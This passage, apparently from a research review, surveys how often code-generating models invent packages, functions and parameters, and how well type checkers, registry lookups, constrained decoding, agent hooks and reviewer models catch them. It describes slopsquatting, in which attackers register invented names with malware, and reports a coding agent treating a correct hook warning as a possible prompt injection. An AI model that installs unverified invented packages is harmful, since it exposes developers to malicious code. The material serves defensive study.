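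However, about 45% of these supposed inventions are real Rust modules, such as `thread`, which is part of the standard library and needs no installation. Zheng and colleagues regard them as modules that the model mistook for crates. Without them, the overall rate would be about 12%. Some might not be mistakes, since `thread::spawn` is correct Rust if the file also contains `use std::thread`.

Five of the ten most common names on their list are standard Rust types with a stray "t" in front: `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`. It seems unlikely that the models wrote these hundreds of times. More likely, the extraction program misread `\t`, the usual code for a tab, and kept the letter. If so, the true rate may be well below 12%.

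### From one answer to thirty

A rate of 2.34% per answer sounds small, but developers make many requests. If each answer independently has a 2.34% chance of containing an invented package, the chance of meeting at least one in 30 answers is one minus the chance that all 30 are clean:

```
1 − (1 − 0.0234)^30 ≈ 0.51
```

The odds are about even for the model with the lowest mention-level rate. The same calculation gives 48% for GPT-5.4-mini and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programming language matters more than the model. With Haiku, the chance over 30 requests is about 72% in Python and 19% in JavaScript.

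Requests are not independent, because a developer tends to stay with one language and one project. Suppose half of all developers write only Python and the other half only JavaScript. The average chance then falls from 51% to about 45%, even though the average rate per answer is the same, because the Python developers get more of the invented packages. Differences between projects would presumably have a similar effect, with some developers meeting invented packages repeatedly and others almost never.

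A bigger problem is that the benchmark doesn't resemble most daily work. Each request stands alone, and half of them come from descriptions of packages. A developer who asks for a change to an existing file has usually installed the packages it needs already, and many such requests involve no new package. Thirty of Churilov's requests may therefore correspond to many more everyday requests. The benchmark also doesn't measure how many invented names anyone would try to install.

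These rates have three other limits. Spracklen and colleagues published the requests in January 2025, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them, which would probably lower their measured rates. The test also didn't involve coding agents, which can look up a package or detect a failed install. Finally, all five models came out before mid-2026, and there seem to be no published measurements yet of how often frontier models released since then invent packages.

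### When the request contains the false name

Most of the requests behind the rates so far have a normal answer. Dasu and colleagues tested faulty requests. They wrote 270 that nobody could fulfil as worded, each with a note explaining why. Some refer to a package, header file or compiler option that doesn't exist. Others require something that a theorem rules out, and a smaller group contains misspelt names and similar traps. They also wrote 91 solvable control requests, which differ from the impossible ones by a small edit.

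Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered each request once. Claude Opus 4.6, which could see the note, then classified the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. An answer that warned that the package might not exist but still used it counted as a hallucination. About a fifth of the hallucinations were of this kind, and two-thirds had no warning.

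The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests, refused 31%, and handled the remaining 15% soundly in another way, for example by correcting a misspelt name. Hallucination rates for individual models ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The rate for dependencies and features that sound plausible but don't exist was 88% among models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and still 61% among those of 80 billion or more.

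The 94% rate mentioned earlier for correctly spelt fictional packages was for npm, compared with 87% for Rust crates and 63% for Python modules. Each type had only 6 to 20 requests, so the differences between registries are approximate.

MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate of the 17 models, but when asked about a fictional npm package for cleaning up HTML, it described the package as a lightweight Microsoft tool and documented its options. A developer would have little reason to doubt such an answer, and developers often clean up HTML to block attacks.

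#### Why 54% and 3% can both be right

One model, DeepSeek V3.2, appears in both tests. In the test by Dasu and colleagues, it hallucinated on all 22 requests that named a fictional npm package or Rust crate. In Churilov's test, it invented a package in 0.81% of its JavaScript answers. The figures are compatible because Churilov measured how often a model invents a name unprompted, while Dasu and colleagues supplied the name and measured how often the model failed to object. They also counted every kind of false claim, not only those about packages.

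The 91 solvable control requests are closer to ordinary use. On these, the 17 models together hallucinated 5% of the time, mostly because of the weaker models, and DeepSeek V3.2 never did. At Churilov's overall rate of 2.66% for DeepSeek, it would hallucinate on two or three of 91 requests, so the two studies roughly agree on similar kinds of requests.

Other studies also found that models invent packages much more often when the request contains a false name. Krishna and colleagues report nearly double the usual rate when the request asked for an invented package, though they made few such requests. Djire and colleagues found increases of up to 45 percentage points when they planted fabricated names.

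*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 300 Python requests, giving the model a second attempt if a checking program flagged a package. The model failed both attempts on 0–10% of requests in several routine categories and on 73% of the requests most clearly designed as bait. This is weak evidence, because half of the flagged names were registered on PyPI. The most frequent of these was `pil`, the lower-case form of Pillow's normal import name.

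How much planted names matter in practice depends on how often developers include a false name in a request by accident, which none of these studies measured. A developer might misremember a name, or copy one from an old tutorial or another assistant's answer. Suppose one request in 100 names a package that doesn't exist, and the model uses it 90% of the time. If the model also invents a package in 2.34% of its other answers, about 3.2% of all answers would contain a false package, and accidental names would cause more than a quarter of those.

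The wording of the request may matter too. In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, models hallucinated on 64% of impossible requests that asked for an example for internal documentation, but on 43–44% of those phrased as a quick question or as coming from a learner. Each request appeared in only one wording, so part of the gap could come from differences between the tasks. If wording does have an effect, a tool that automatically turns work tickets into instructions could be more likely to get code for a package that doesn't exist than a person asking for the same thing in a chat.

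## Benchmark measurements of invented functions, parameters and imports

Looking up a package name in a registry usually shows whether the package exists. Functions and parameters have no such central list, and whether a name is valid depends on the object before the dot, the installed version of the library and sometimes the surrounding code.

One of the false completions in the benchmark by Erfanian and colleagues is `column('service', sa.String, nullable=False)`. It fails because the Python database library SQLAlchemy has both a `Column` and a `column`, and only the capitalised one accepts the setting `nullable`. The same line would work with a capital C.

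A library's documentation can omit names that the library contains. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) reports that PyTorch has included `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, but its official documentation didn't list the name until July 2024. Until then, a checker that relied on the documentation would have counted correct uses of `torch.Size` as invented. Cipollone and colleagues therefore installed 29 versions of three Python libraries, listed what each one contained and compared the lists with the documentation. They still couldn't settle 3.4% of the entries.

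Parameters are even harder to check because some functions accept any keyword and pass it on to other code, so a valid parameter may be missing from the function's own list. Each benchmark handles these problems differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

### One real function, several invented names

The Android example from earlier shows how a model can know the right function and still invent the names needed to use it. Android's media player used to take the type of sound as a single number. The newer function takes an object, which the programmer has to build first:

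```java
// Old
player.setAudioStreamType(AudioManager.STREAM_MUSIC);

// New
player.setAudioAttributes(
    new AudioAttributes.Builder()
        .setUsage(AudioAttributes.USAGE_MEDIA)
        .setContentType(AudioAttributes.CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC)
        .build());
```

Tileria and colleagues named `setAudioAttributes` in the prompt, so the model didn't have to find it. But using it requires a builder, the builder's methods and their constants. For some of these, the model wrote `setStreamType` and `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which look like blends of the old and new interfaces.

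The researchers gave 51 such updates to two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Codestral 22B. Qwen's answers contained invented names in 26 cases and Codestral's in 21. Many answers had more than one, and Qwen's 26 contained 43 in total. Of those, 15 were constants, imports and similar names that don't exist, and 28 were methods that the object doesn't have. These rates are probably higher than for updates in general, because the researchers preferred cases that require new objects over simple renames.

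Code can be wrong even if every name in it exists. Tileria and colleagues suggest correcting the example by passing `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` to `setUsage`, but that constant belongs with `setContentType`. Android stores both kinds of constant as numbers, so the app would compile but label the music as a voice call.

### Completions tested by running them

The benchmark by Erfanian and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, came out in May 2026 and has 1,951 samples in seven languages: C++, C#, Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript. They built it in several steps:

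- **Making the pairs.** They took files from public GitHub repositories and cut a short gap in each, usually a line or two. Claude Sonnet then wrote a false version of the missing code by changing a single method, parameter, variable or import. Its instructions were to make the invention plausible.
- **Selecting hard cases.** Four other models reviewed both versions. The researchers kept a pair only if at least one reviewer accepted the false version or at least two rejected the correct one. They also searched for more code like the cases that had misled the reviewers, and ran the whole cycle three times.
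- **Running the code.** Both versions then had to pass the run-time test described earlier. Only about 5% of the collected files could run without other files from the same project, and the researchers discarded the rest.
- **Human review.** Three experts looked at the remaining 1,957 pairs, rejected 6 and edited 207.

The 1,951 samples contain only 950 different gaps because some gaps have several false versions. Eleven open models from 2023 and 2024 filled in the gaps, given only the code before and after each one.

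The main score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. A completion passes here if the whole file then compiles and runs without an error. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, scored 84.5%, and the worst, StarCoder2 7B, scored 19.3%. Larger models usually did better, but Qwen's 3-billion-parameter version beat its 7-billion-parameter version by 76.7% to 71.1%, and the researchers could not identify why.

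The best model's 15.5% failure rate counts files that fail for other reasons, such as a missing bracket, as well as those with invented names. StarCoder2 often kept writing past the end of the gap, which may explain much of its low score. But a completion that calls a real but unsuitable function can pass, because nothing checks whether the program does its job.

Imports were the hardest category for every size of Qwen model. The 32B version passed 77.1% of the gaps with a false import, compared with 85.1% for methods, 90.0% for undefined variables and 90.6% for parameters. Erfanian and colleagues suggest that nearby code often gives clues to a method or variable, whereas an import requires knowing which modules exist. But the categories describe the false version that Claude wrote, not the tested model's own mistake, so a model may fail an import gap by importing a real module that is wrong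 for the file.

The researchers also measured how often a completion was more similar to the planted false version than to the correct one. This happened in 0.7–2.0% of samples, depending on the model. A completion could count without matching the false version exactly, and one with a different invented name might not count at all. StarCoder2 15B had the lowest rate, 0.7%, even though 63% of its completions failed to run. The measure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model invents names of its own.

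None of these figures is a rate for everyday programming. The selection removed many easy cases, including about 42% of the first batch of candidates, and the files depend on library versions from April to September 2025, which are newer than any of the tested models. Both choices probably make the benchmark harder than ordinary completion. But the benchmark also leaves out files that rely on the rest of a project, where a model that isn't shown the internal functions has to guess their names.

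#### Differences between languages

The kinds of names that models invent vary by programming language. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in which models write tests for existing projects, invented libraries made up more than 76% of the invented names and related faults in Ruby and PHP. In Go, invented libraries made up 23.2%, and invented functions attributed to real libraries made up 71.2%.

When the models also received context from the project, invented libraries fell to 3.9% of the faults in Go and invented functions rose to 85.9%. The models may not have invented more functions, since a drop in invented libraries would by itself raise the share of other faults.

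### How often whole answers use features that don't exist

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) examined complete answers to programming requests from three sets of Python tasks with tests: DS-1000 for data science, and ODEX and BigCodeBench for a wider range of libraries. According to the abstract, models used non-existent library features in 8.1–40% of responses.

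That range appears to be a share of errors rather than of responses, because the body of the paper describes it that way and the detailed results give 8.1–44.9% on that basis. On DS-1000, for example, 23.2% of GPT-4's answers failed to run, and non-existent features accounted for 8.1% of the errors, or about 1.9% of all answers.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues give shares of all answers only for three small open models, ranging from 5.4% to 22.2%. For the commercial models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, the same multiplication gives roughly 2–3% on DS-1000 and 6–8% on BigCodeBench. These estimates are probably close, because the multiplication reproduces the published figures for two of the small models on BigCodeBench. It doesn't work for ODEX, where its results are well above the published figures.

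Even the corrected figures include many cases that aren't inventions. The researchers counted every error caused by a missing attribute, a failed import, a missing module or a wrong type, so they also counted calls to real functions with the wrong type of data.

Some of their examples of "imaginary" features are real. `tf.Session()` was a standard part of the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Older versions of scikit-learn included `sklearn.externals.joblib`. `numpy_indexed` is a real package that was evidently not installed in the test environment.

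The researchers also blamed some errors on unclear requests. Among the 200 failures they inspected from each benchmark, these accounted for about a third in ODEX and BigCodeBench, but only 1% in DS-1000, whose prompts are longer. For instance, a request might mention a "dataset" without saying what kind. If the model writes code for a pandas table and the test supplies a NumPy array, the code fails when it calls a method that only the table has.

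All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier, except Qwen3 8B, which came out in 2025. So even when read correctly, the 8.1–40% range is a historical result and shouldn't be quoted as the rate for current assistants.

### Common and rare functions

The clearest evidence that familiarity matters also comes from older models. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) created CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud libraries. They counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They checked each answer by testing whether the model's call fitted a dummy function with the right parameters.

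GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 93.7% of the functions that appeared more than 100 times, but for only 38.6% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. All 12 models did worse on the rarer functions. The rate for the smallest model, DeepSeekCoder 1.3B, fell from 79.0% to 5.2%.

These results fit the theory about rarely seen facts better than package names do, since some of these functions appear only a few times in public code. But the failures include wrong arguments and calls to the wrong real function, so GPT-4o's invention rate for rare functions is lower than its 61.4% failure rate. Rare functions are also often new, and a model may have finished training before some of them existed.

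#### What documentation changed

Jain and colleagues then added documentation to the prompts. With the small model StarCoder2 3B, adding the correct function's name raised the overall share of valid calls only from 41.8% to 52.7%. Also adding a list of the function's arguments raised it to 86.8%, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in the parameters.

That test always supplied the right page, but another used a search that found it only half the time. With this search, GPT-4o's rate of valid calls rose from 38.6% to 47.9% for rare functions but fell from 93.7% to 54.6% for common ones. Irrelevant pages led the model away from functions it could call correctly without them.

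A more selective approach avoided most of this harm. The system fetched documentation only if the model's first attempt used a function missing from an index of real ones, or if the model had given part of the function's name a probability below 80%. With this approach, GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 94.2% of common functions and 55.4% of rare ones. The system looked up documentation for 3.4% of the common functions and 50.6% of the rare ones.

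### Functions that change between versions

Cipollone and colleagues provide the most recent figures for commercial models with LibEvoBench, a benchmark that covers PyTorch and the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy. In one task, a model receives the library version, a description of a function, and real code from GitHub with the call to that function missing. It has to supply the call without using tools or extended reasoning.

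The table shows how often models named a function that doesn't appear in any of the versions the researchers examined. It covers only functions added, removed or changed between those versions.

| Model | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.6% | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.7% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
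| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.3% | 9.3% | 8.4% |

OpenAI's models improved a great deal, mostly after GPT-5.1. But the newer Sonnet 4.6 invented more functions than Sonnet 4 in all three libraries.

GPT-5.5 more often chose a real function that wasn't the expected one, in 5–13% of cases. Some of those choices may be fine, because the scoring accepts only the function the original developer used. Functions from the wrong version were rare, at about 1% or less for GPT-5.5.

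Invented parameters declined much less. When the researchers supplied the function's name and asked for the arguments, 2.5–5.4% of GPT-4.1's parameters did not exist in any version of the library, depending on the library, compared with 2.4–5.0% for GPT-5.5. On NumPy, the rates for all ten commercial models were between 4.8% and 6.2%. This similarity is suspicious, and some of these parameters may be valid ones that the researchers' lists missed, for the reason given earlier.

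Models did worse when they had to list all of a function's parameters from memory. Of the parameters GPT-5.5 listed, 6–16% were unknown and another 4–6% belonged only to other versions. An ordinary call usually needs only a few parameters, so a model can often leave out the less certain ones.

Telling the models which library version to use made no measurable difference to accuracy, but describing the function raised it by 10–20 percentage points. Adding "use PyTorch 2.1" to a prompt is therefore unlikely to help much on its own.

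Models can write code that fails to run even when they have full documentation. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 older models information about 270 changes to Python libraries. When the models had only a short note on the change, 42.55% of the generated examples ran, compared with 66.36% when they had full documentation. These rates exclude examples that didn't adopt the change, so the share of all examples that adopted it and ran was lower. Wrong parameters were a common cause of failure.

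LibEvoBench checks names and parameters but doesn't run the completed programs. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduced VersionExec, which runs each answer under both an old and a new version of the library. VersionExec includes only tasks that GPT-5.4 failed under at least one of the two versions, so its scores don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary work.

No published study seems to have measured invented functions or parameters in the frontier models of late 2026. The newest commercial models in LibEvoBench are GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and Sonnet 4.6, from February. A more recent study, by Dasu and colleagues in September 2026, tested only open-weight models. The best estimate for a leading commercial model is therefore GPT-5.5's rate of 0.5–3.7%, which applies only to changed functions in three very popular libraries. Rates for obscure libraries are probably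 higher, judging by the results for rare cloud functions.

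## Tests of automatic checks on generated code

Several automatic checks can catch a faulty suggestion before a developer relies on it. Whoever runs the model can restrict what it writes, the editor can run a type checker or linter, and another tool can look up package names before installation. A second model can review the code, and the developer can run it. The table shows which faults each check can catch at best.

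| Check | Invented package | Invented function or parameter | Unused import | Real package that is wrong or malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting install commands to registered names | Yes | No | No | No |
| Type checker or linter | Yes, but real packages that aren't installed get the same warning | Often | Yes | No |
| Registry lookup | Yes | No | No | No |
| Review by a second model | Often | Often | Not tested | Not tested |
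| Running the code | If the import runs | If that line runs | No | No |

### Restricting package names as the model writes

A registry can supply a complete list of its package names, so software can stop a model from writing any other name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 706,618 names on PyPI. When the model writes `pip install` in a code block, the software blocks every token that can't lead to a name on the list, until the command ends.

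For example, code imports Google's Protocol Buffers library as `google.protobuf`, but the PyPI package is named `protobuf`. A model may therefore try to write `pip install google-protobuf`. The software allows `google-`, because many real names start that way, but blocks `protobuf` as the next token if no listed name starts with `google-protobuf`. The model can't go back and delete `google-`, so it might end up with `google-cloud-storage`, a real package that is no use here.

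Liu and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 requests each. Without the restriction, 3.3–8.4% of the packages the models named were invented, compared with none when it was applied, a result that follows almost by definition from the method. Answers took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long with the restriction. Liu and colleagues put the extra time at 0.05–0.3 seconds per answer, but their detailed results show almost 0.6 seconds for CodeLlama.

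The researchers didn't measure whether the packages suited the task. The models' scores on HumanEval stayed the same, but its short programming problems rarely call for an install command. The method also doesn't cover import lines or files that list a project's dependencies, and it requires control over how the model chooses tokens, which most users of commercial assistants don't have.

#### Extending the restriction to functions

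Functions are harder to restrict, because the software needs a description of every library. Miranda-Pena and colleagues generated a grammar, or rules for what may come next, from the documentation inside Python libraries. They used it to restrict three small open models on three sets of tasks. The share of answers with non-existent library features fell in six of the nine combinations and rose in the other three. The share of correct answers also fell in six. The restriction increased the average time per answer from 22 seconds to 35.

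In one task, a model had to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart with a line running to each point. Without the grammar, it used the setting `use_line_collection`, which the installed plotting library didn't accept. With the grammar, it used only valid settings, but the plot still wasn't horizontal, because blocking invalid names didn't teach the model how to draw one.

### Retrieval, self-checking and retraining

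Other methods try to make the model less likely to invent names in the first place. Spracklen and colleagues compared three of them on two open models:

- **Retrieval.** The software searches a database for text relevant to the request and adds it to the prompt. Here it added five short descriptions of real packages, the method mentioned earlier.
- **Self-refinement.** The model judges whether the packages it named are valid and tries again if it rejects any, up to five times.
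- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained the models further on 560,000 earlier responses, after removing those with invented packages.

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

These are mention-level rates. Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama, which tends to call any package name valid.

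Fine-tuning reduced invented packages the most but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Liu and colleagues report a much larger drop for CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%. The training examples asked for lists of packages, not code, which might explain part of the decline. Few developers would accept half as many correct programs in exchange for fewer invented packages.

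#### Retrieval can backfire

Djire and colleagues tested retrieval on their eight small models in four languages. The average rate of invented packages fell from 22% to 11% in Python, from 35% to 12% in Ruby and from 38% to 13% in Rust. In JavaScript, it rose from 23% to 36%, and seven of the eight models got worse. They suspect the cause was the npm database or the way their system searched it. Jain and colleagues had a similar problem when irrelevant documentation led GPT-4o away from functions it had already learned.

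Retrieval also gave uneven protection when the request itself contained a false name. It reduced the rate for Gemma 3 4B from 77% to 11% in Python, but only from 90% to 83% in Ruby.

In the same tests, greedy decoding lowered the rate from 29.7% to 25.6%, averaged over all models and languages. The size of the effect is doubtful, though. For two of the eight models, the published rates for greedy decoding and ordinary random sampling are identical in all four languages, which looks like a mix-up in the data.

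A method can also lower the rate of invented packages partly by making the model name fewer packages. With self-refinement, the eight models named about half as many Python packages, and the share that were invented fell from 24.7% to 19.0%.

### Type checkers and linters

Once the code is in the editor, a type checker can compare each call with what the library offers. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran two type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on six models' answers to the three sets of Python tasks described earlier. Mypy relies mainly on types that programmers declare, while Pyright also works out many undeclared ones. The researchers gave both tools type stubs, files that list a library's functions and the inputs they accept. They also tried using their grammar to check finished answers.

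The type checkers detected 14–85% of the library hallucinations, depending on the tool, the model and the tasks. The grammar detected only 6–20%. Mypy and the grammar did best on missing modules and failed imports, and Pyright did better on missing methods and wrong arguments. Mypy took about one second per answer and Pyright about two and a half seconds.

#### Why "almost no false alarms" is misleading

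Miranda-Pena and colleagues report a precision of 1 for these detections, meaning every warning was justified. But they apparently calculated it only on answers already known to contain a library hallucination, so false alarms were hardly possible.

False alarms were common across all answers. Only 34% of the GPT-4 answers to BigCodeBench that Pyright flagged contained an error, and Pyright missed 80% of the faulty answers. It did better on GPT-4's DS-1000 answers, where half of its warnings were justified and it found 62% of the faulty answers.

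The tools also flagged some failed answers for the wrong reason. Miranda-Pena and colleagues inspected 200 failed answers from each set by hand. In the DS-1000 sample, Mypy or Pyright flagged 56.7% of the answers but found the actual fault in only 37.6%. The figures were 23% and 10% for BigCodeBench, and 19% and 4% for ODEX. A warning about the wrong line may still make a developer look more closely, but it doesn't identify the invented name.

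The researchers then estimated that a better static tool could plausibly catch at most 77% of these faults in DS-1000, 70.5% in ODEX and 48.5% in BigCodeBench. The limit is probably higher for true inventions, because many of the BigCodeBench failures came from unclear requests or faulty tests.

#### What static analysis cannot see in Python

Some names exist only once the program has read its data. The pandas library lets code refer to a column of a table as if it were part of the table object:

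```python
table = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
print(table.total_sales)
```

This works if the file has a column called `total_sales`. Otherwise Python raises an `AttributeError`, just as it would for an invented method. No tool can determine from the code alone which will happen, because the column names are in `sales.csv`.

Types can depend on the data too. Selecting one column of a pandas table can produce a different kind of object from selecting two, and the two objects may not have the same methods. Stubs can also be too vague. In an example from Miranda-Pena and colleagues, a model passes a list of pairs to NumPy's `random.choice`, which requires a one-dimensional list. The stub doesn't specify the number of dimensions, so neither type checker reports an error.

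Tools can also raise false alarms about real names. The grammar rejected `tf.int32`, a standard TensorFlow type, because the type was missing from the documentation used to build the grammar.

#### Checking against documentation in a stricter language

Java programmers have to declare more types, which makes static checking easier. Tileria and colleagues built a checker for their Android updates that works on short pieces of code, without compiling the whole app. It turns Android's official documentation into a table of classes, constants and methods, including inherited methods. It then goes through each chain of calls from left to right. For `builder.setUsage(x).build()`, it finds the type of `builder`, confirms that it has a `setUsage` method, looks up what `setUsage` returns, and checks that the result has a `build` method.

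The checker found 73% of the hallucinations in Qwen2.5's code and 90% of those in Codestral's, with no false alarms. GPT-5 mini, acting as a reviewer, found 67% and 56% respectively, and half of its warnings about Codestral's code were wrong. The test was small, with 51 updates per model.

The checker misses wrong argument types, so it would accept the mistake described earlier, in which `setUsage` receives a constant meant for `setContentType`. It also handles callbacks poorly. Callbacks are functions that a program passes to a library for it to call later.

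Tileria and colleagues also tested CodeBLEU, a common score for how closely generated code resembles a correct solution. Qwen2.5's answers with invented names had a median score of 0.84, slightly above the 0.83 for answers without them. One wrong name changes very little of the text, so a high score is not evidence that the names in the code exist.

### Looking up packages before installation

A registry lookup is quick and works with any model. However, pip and npm already fail to install a package that doesn't exist, so the lookup mostly gives an earlier warning of a harmless failure. An invented name is dangerous when someone has registered it, and a lookup that only checks whether the name exists won't flag it.

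Spracklen and colleagues call this kind of filtering ineffective as a defence, because an attacker can publish a package under an invented name and so add that name to the list of valid packages. The same objection applies to restricting the model to registered names. Churilov found that only about 1% of invented names were registered within six months, but at least one was registered with malware, and a lookup offers no protection against such packages.

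An existing package can also be the wrong one without being malicious. Raj and Sahu found names such as `skimage` and `faiss` on PyPI, although developers would normally want `scikit-image` and either `faiss-cpu` or `faiss-gpu`. Their detector therefore adds a classifier as a second step, to check registered packages for suspicious signs. The number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub provide 82% of the classifier's signal, and an attacker could fake both fairly easily. The classifier also flagged `taskgraph`, a name that Raj and Sahu say belongs to Mozilla, so some of its warnings may be false alarms.

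The detector also has a short list of import names that differ from install names. For example, OpenCV is imported as `cv2` but installed as `opencv-python`. The detector uses the list only if PyPI has no package with the import name. If an attacker registered `cv2`, the detector would examine the attacker's package instead of assuming that the developer meant OpenCV.

A company's list of approved packages avoids much of this problem, but somebody has to maintain it. Commercial tools such as Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain check install commands against databases of known malware. They can stop reported malicious packages, but not new ones or harmless packages that do the wrong job.

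#### Checking an agent's dependency files

Coding agents often write package names straight into a dependency file, such as `requirements.txt` for Python or `package.json` for JavaScript. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a hook, a program that the agent's software runs automatically at a fixed point, in this case before the agent saves one of these files. The hook looks up each dependency in the registry, blocks the edit if a package doesn't exist or its version is out of date, and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try again.

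Most of the evidence concerns outdated package versions. The researchers gave 60 tasks, three times each, to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Without the hook, Opus chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek did so in 39%. With the hook, Opus corrected the version in 39 of 42 such runs, and DeepSeek in 52 of 54.

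Sharma and colleagues report only one simulated case of an invented package. They told Claude Code to add a non-existent Java package without looking it up, and the hook blocked the edit. This shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it would help in practice.

The hook also allows any install command that doesn't specify a version, because the package manager will fetch the latest one. It would therefore allow `npm install express-fastrouter` without looking up the name. The command would fail if nobody had registered that name, but if an attacker had, it would install the attacker's package.

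An agent may also treat a correct warning as suspicious. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs with the hook, DeepSeek flagged the message as a possible prompt injection (text planted to manipulate the model). The hook recommended releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in one run the model's output firmly denied that version 7 of a tool existed. Opus never flagged the message this way, probably because Claude Code instructs the model to treat hook messages as coming from the user.

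### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model can spot an invented name without a list of every library, but it may lack the same information as the model that wrote the code. Erfanian and colleagues tested eight reviewing models on their 1,951 pairs of correct and false completions. Each model classified the two versions separately as correct or incorrect. It got credit for a pair only if it classified both versions correctly, so a model that approved everything would score zero.

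| Reviewer | Correct versions accepted | False versions rejected | Both right | Both right, imports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 96.9% | 91.2% | 88.2% | 75.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 86.5% | 82.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 83.6% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.4% | 84.9% | 74.8% | 69.2% |
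| GPT-4.1-mini | 86.9% | 80.3% | 67.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 71.6% | 52.3% | 48.7% |

Imports were the hardest category for five of the eight reviewers, including the best one. They were also the hardest for the Qwen models that wrote completions. Undefined variables were the easiest category for all eight reviewers.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-5.2-Codex. It was one of the four models used to choose the hard cases, so the benchmark over-represents pairs that it got wrong. The table also omits the frontier models of late 2026, which may well do better.

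#### How many warnings would be right

Half of the completions in this test were false, far more than in ordinary use. If 3 of every 100 suggestions contained an invented name and the reviewers performed as they did in the test, Claude Opus 4.5 would catch 2.8 of the 3 but also reject about 1.7 correct suggestions, so almost two in five of its warnings would be wrong. GPT-4o-mini would catch about 2 and reject 20 correct suggestions, so nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. Everyday code should be easier to review than these selected cases, but a weak reviewer could still produce more false alarms than useful warnings.

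The reviewers in this test saw only the code. An assistant that can also search the project or look up a package would have better evidence, at least for names it can check that way.

### Running the code

Running a program shows whether the names it uses exist, but only for the lines that run, and only in the right environment. When Erfanian and colleagues ran their pairs, only about 40% behaved as expected on the first attempt, even though the researchers had already removed files that depended on the rest of a project. Claude Sonnet then helped fix the test environments, for example by adding missing system libraries, which raised the share to about 75%.

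Code that runs can still be wrong. In the tests by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, 76.8% of GPT-4's answers to DS-1000 ran without an error, but only 47.7% were correct. The researchers then gave the failing code and its error message to o3-mini for repair. The share that ran rose to 85.3%, but the share that was correct rose only to 49.3%, because most of the repairs removed the error without solving the task. Adding Mypy's or Pyright's findings didn't improve these results.

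Software tests can catch wrong results as well as crashes, but only if someone has written good tests, and only in the code those tests run.

Running the code is also a poor defence against slopsquatting. Installing a Python or JavaScript package can run code chosen by its publisher, so a malicious package can do damage before the developer's own program starts. Any check for malicious packages has to happen before installation, unless the package is installed in an isolated environment without access to passwords or private files.

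## Experiments with agents that install and run code

A coding agent usually runs the code it writes, which exposes many invented names without the developer's help. If the agent calls a compression function that doesn't exist, Python raises an error, the agent tries something else, and the developer may see only the working version. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) uses a similar example and argues that a realistic environment would catch the invention at once.

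An invented package name or download address is risky because it may match something real. If nothing exists under that name, the command fails and the agent tries again. If something does, the agent can download it, and perhaps run it, before anyone has read the name. A simple registry lookup won't prevent this, because it only checks that the name exists.

### Repairs that the developer doesn't see

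*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs in which an agent tried to fix problems in Python projects. In 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones, the agent took at least one action that relied on something missing from its environment, such as importing `env` from a module that contains only `Env`.

Many of the 9,595 faulty actions didn't involve invented names in the sense used here. Files and folders accounted for 43%, and misuse of the agent's own tools for 15%. The other 42% concerned Python modules, packages and functions, and occurred in 23% of the runs. Some of the missing packages were probably real but not installed.

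Shan and colleagues could follow what happened next in 1,606 cases. In about 70% of them, the agent eventually ran the intended command correctly, after a median of three steps. In the other 30%, it never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 steps and failed the task. The missing name may not have caused all those failures. The runs come from an existing public collection, so newer agents may recover more often.

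### Wrong owners for new repositories

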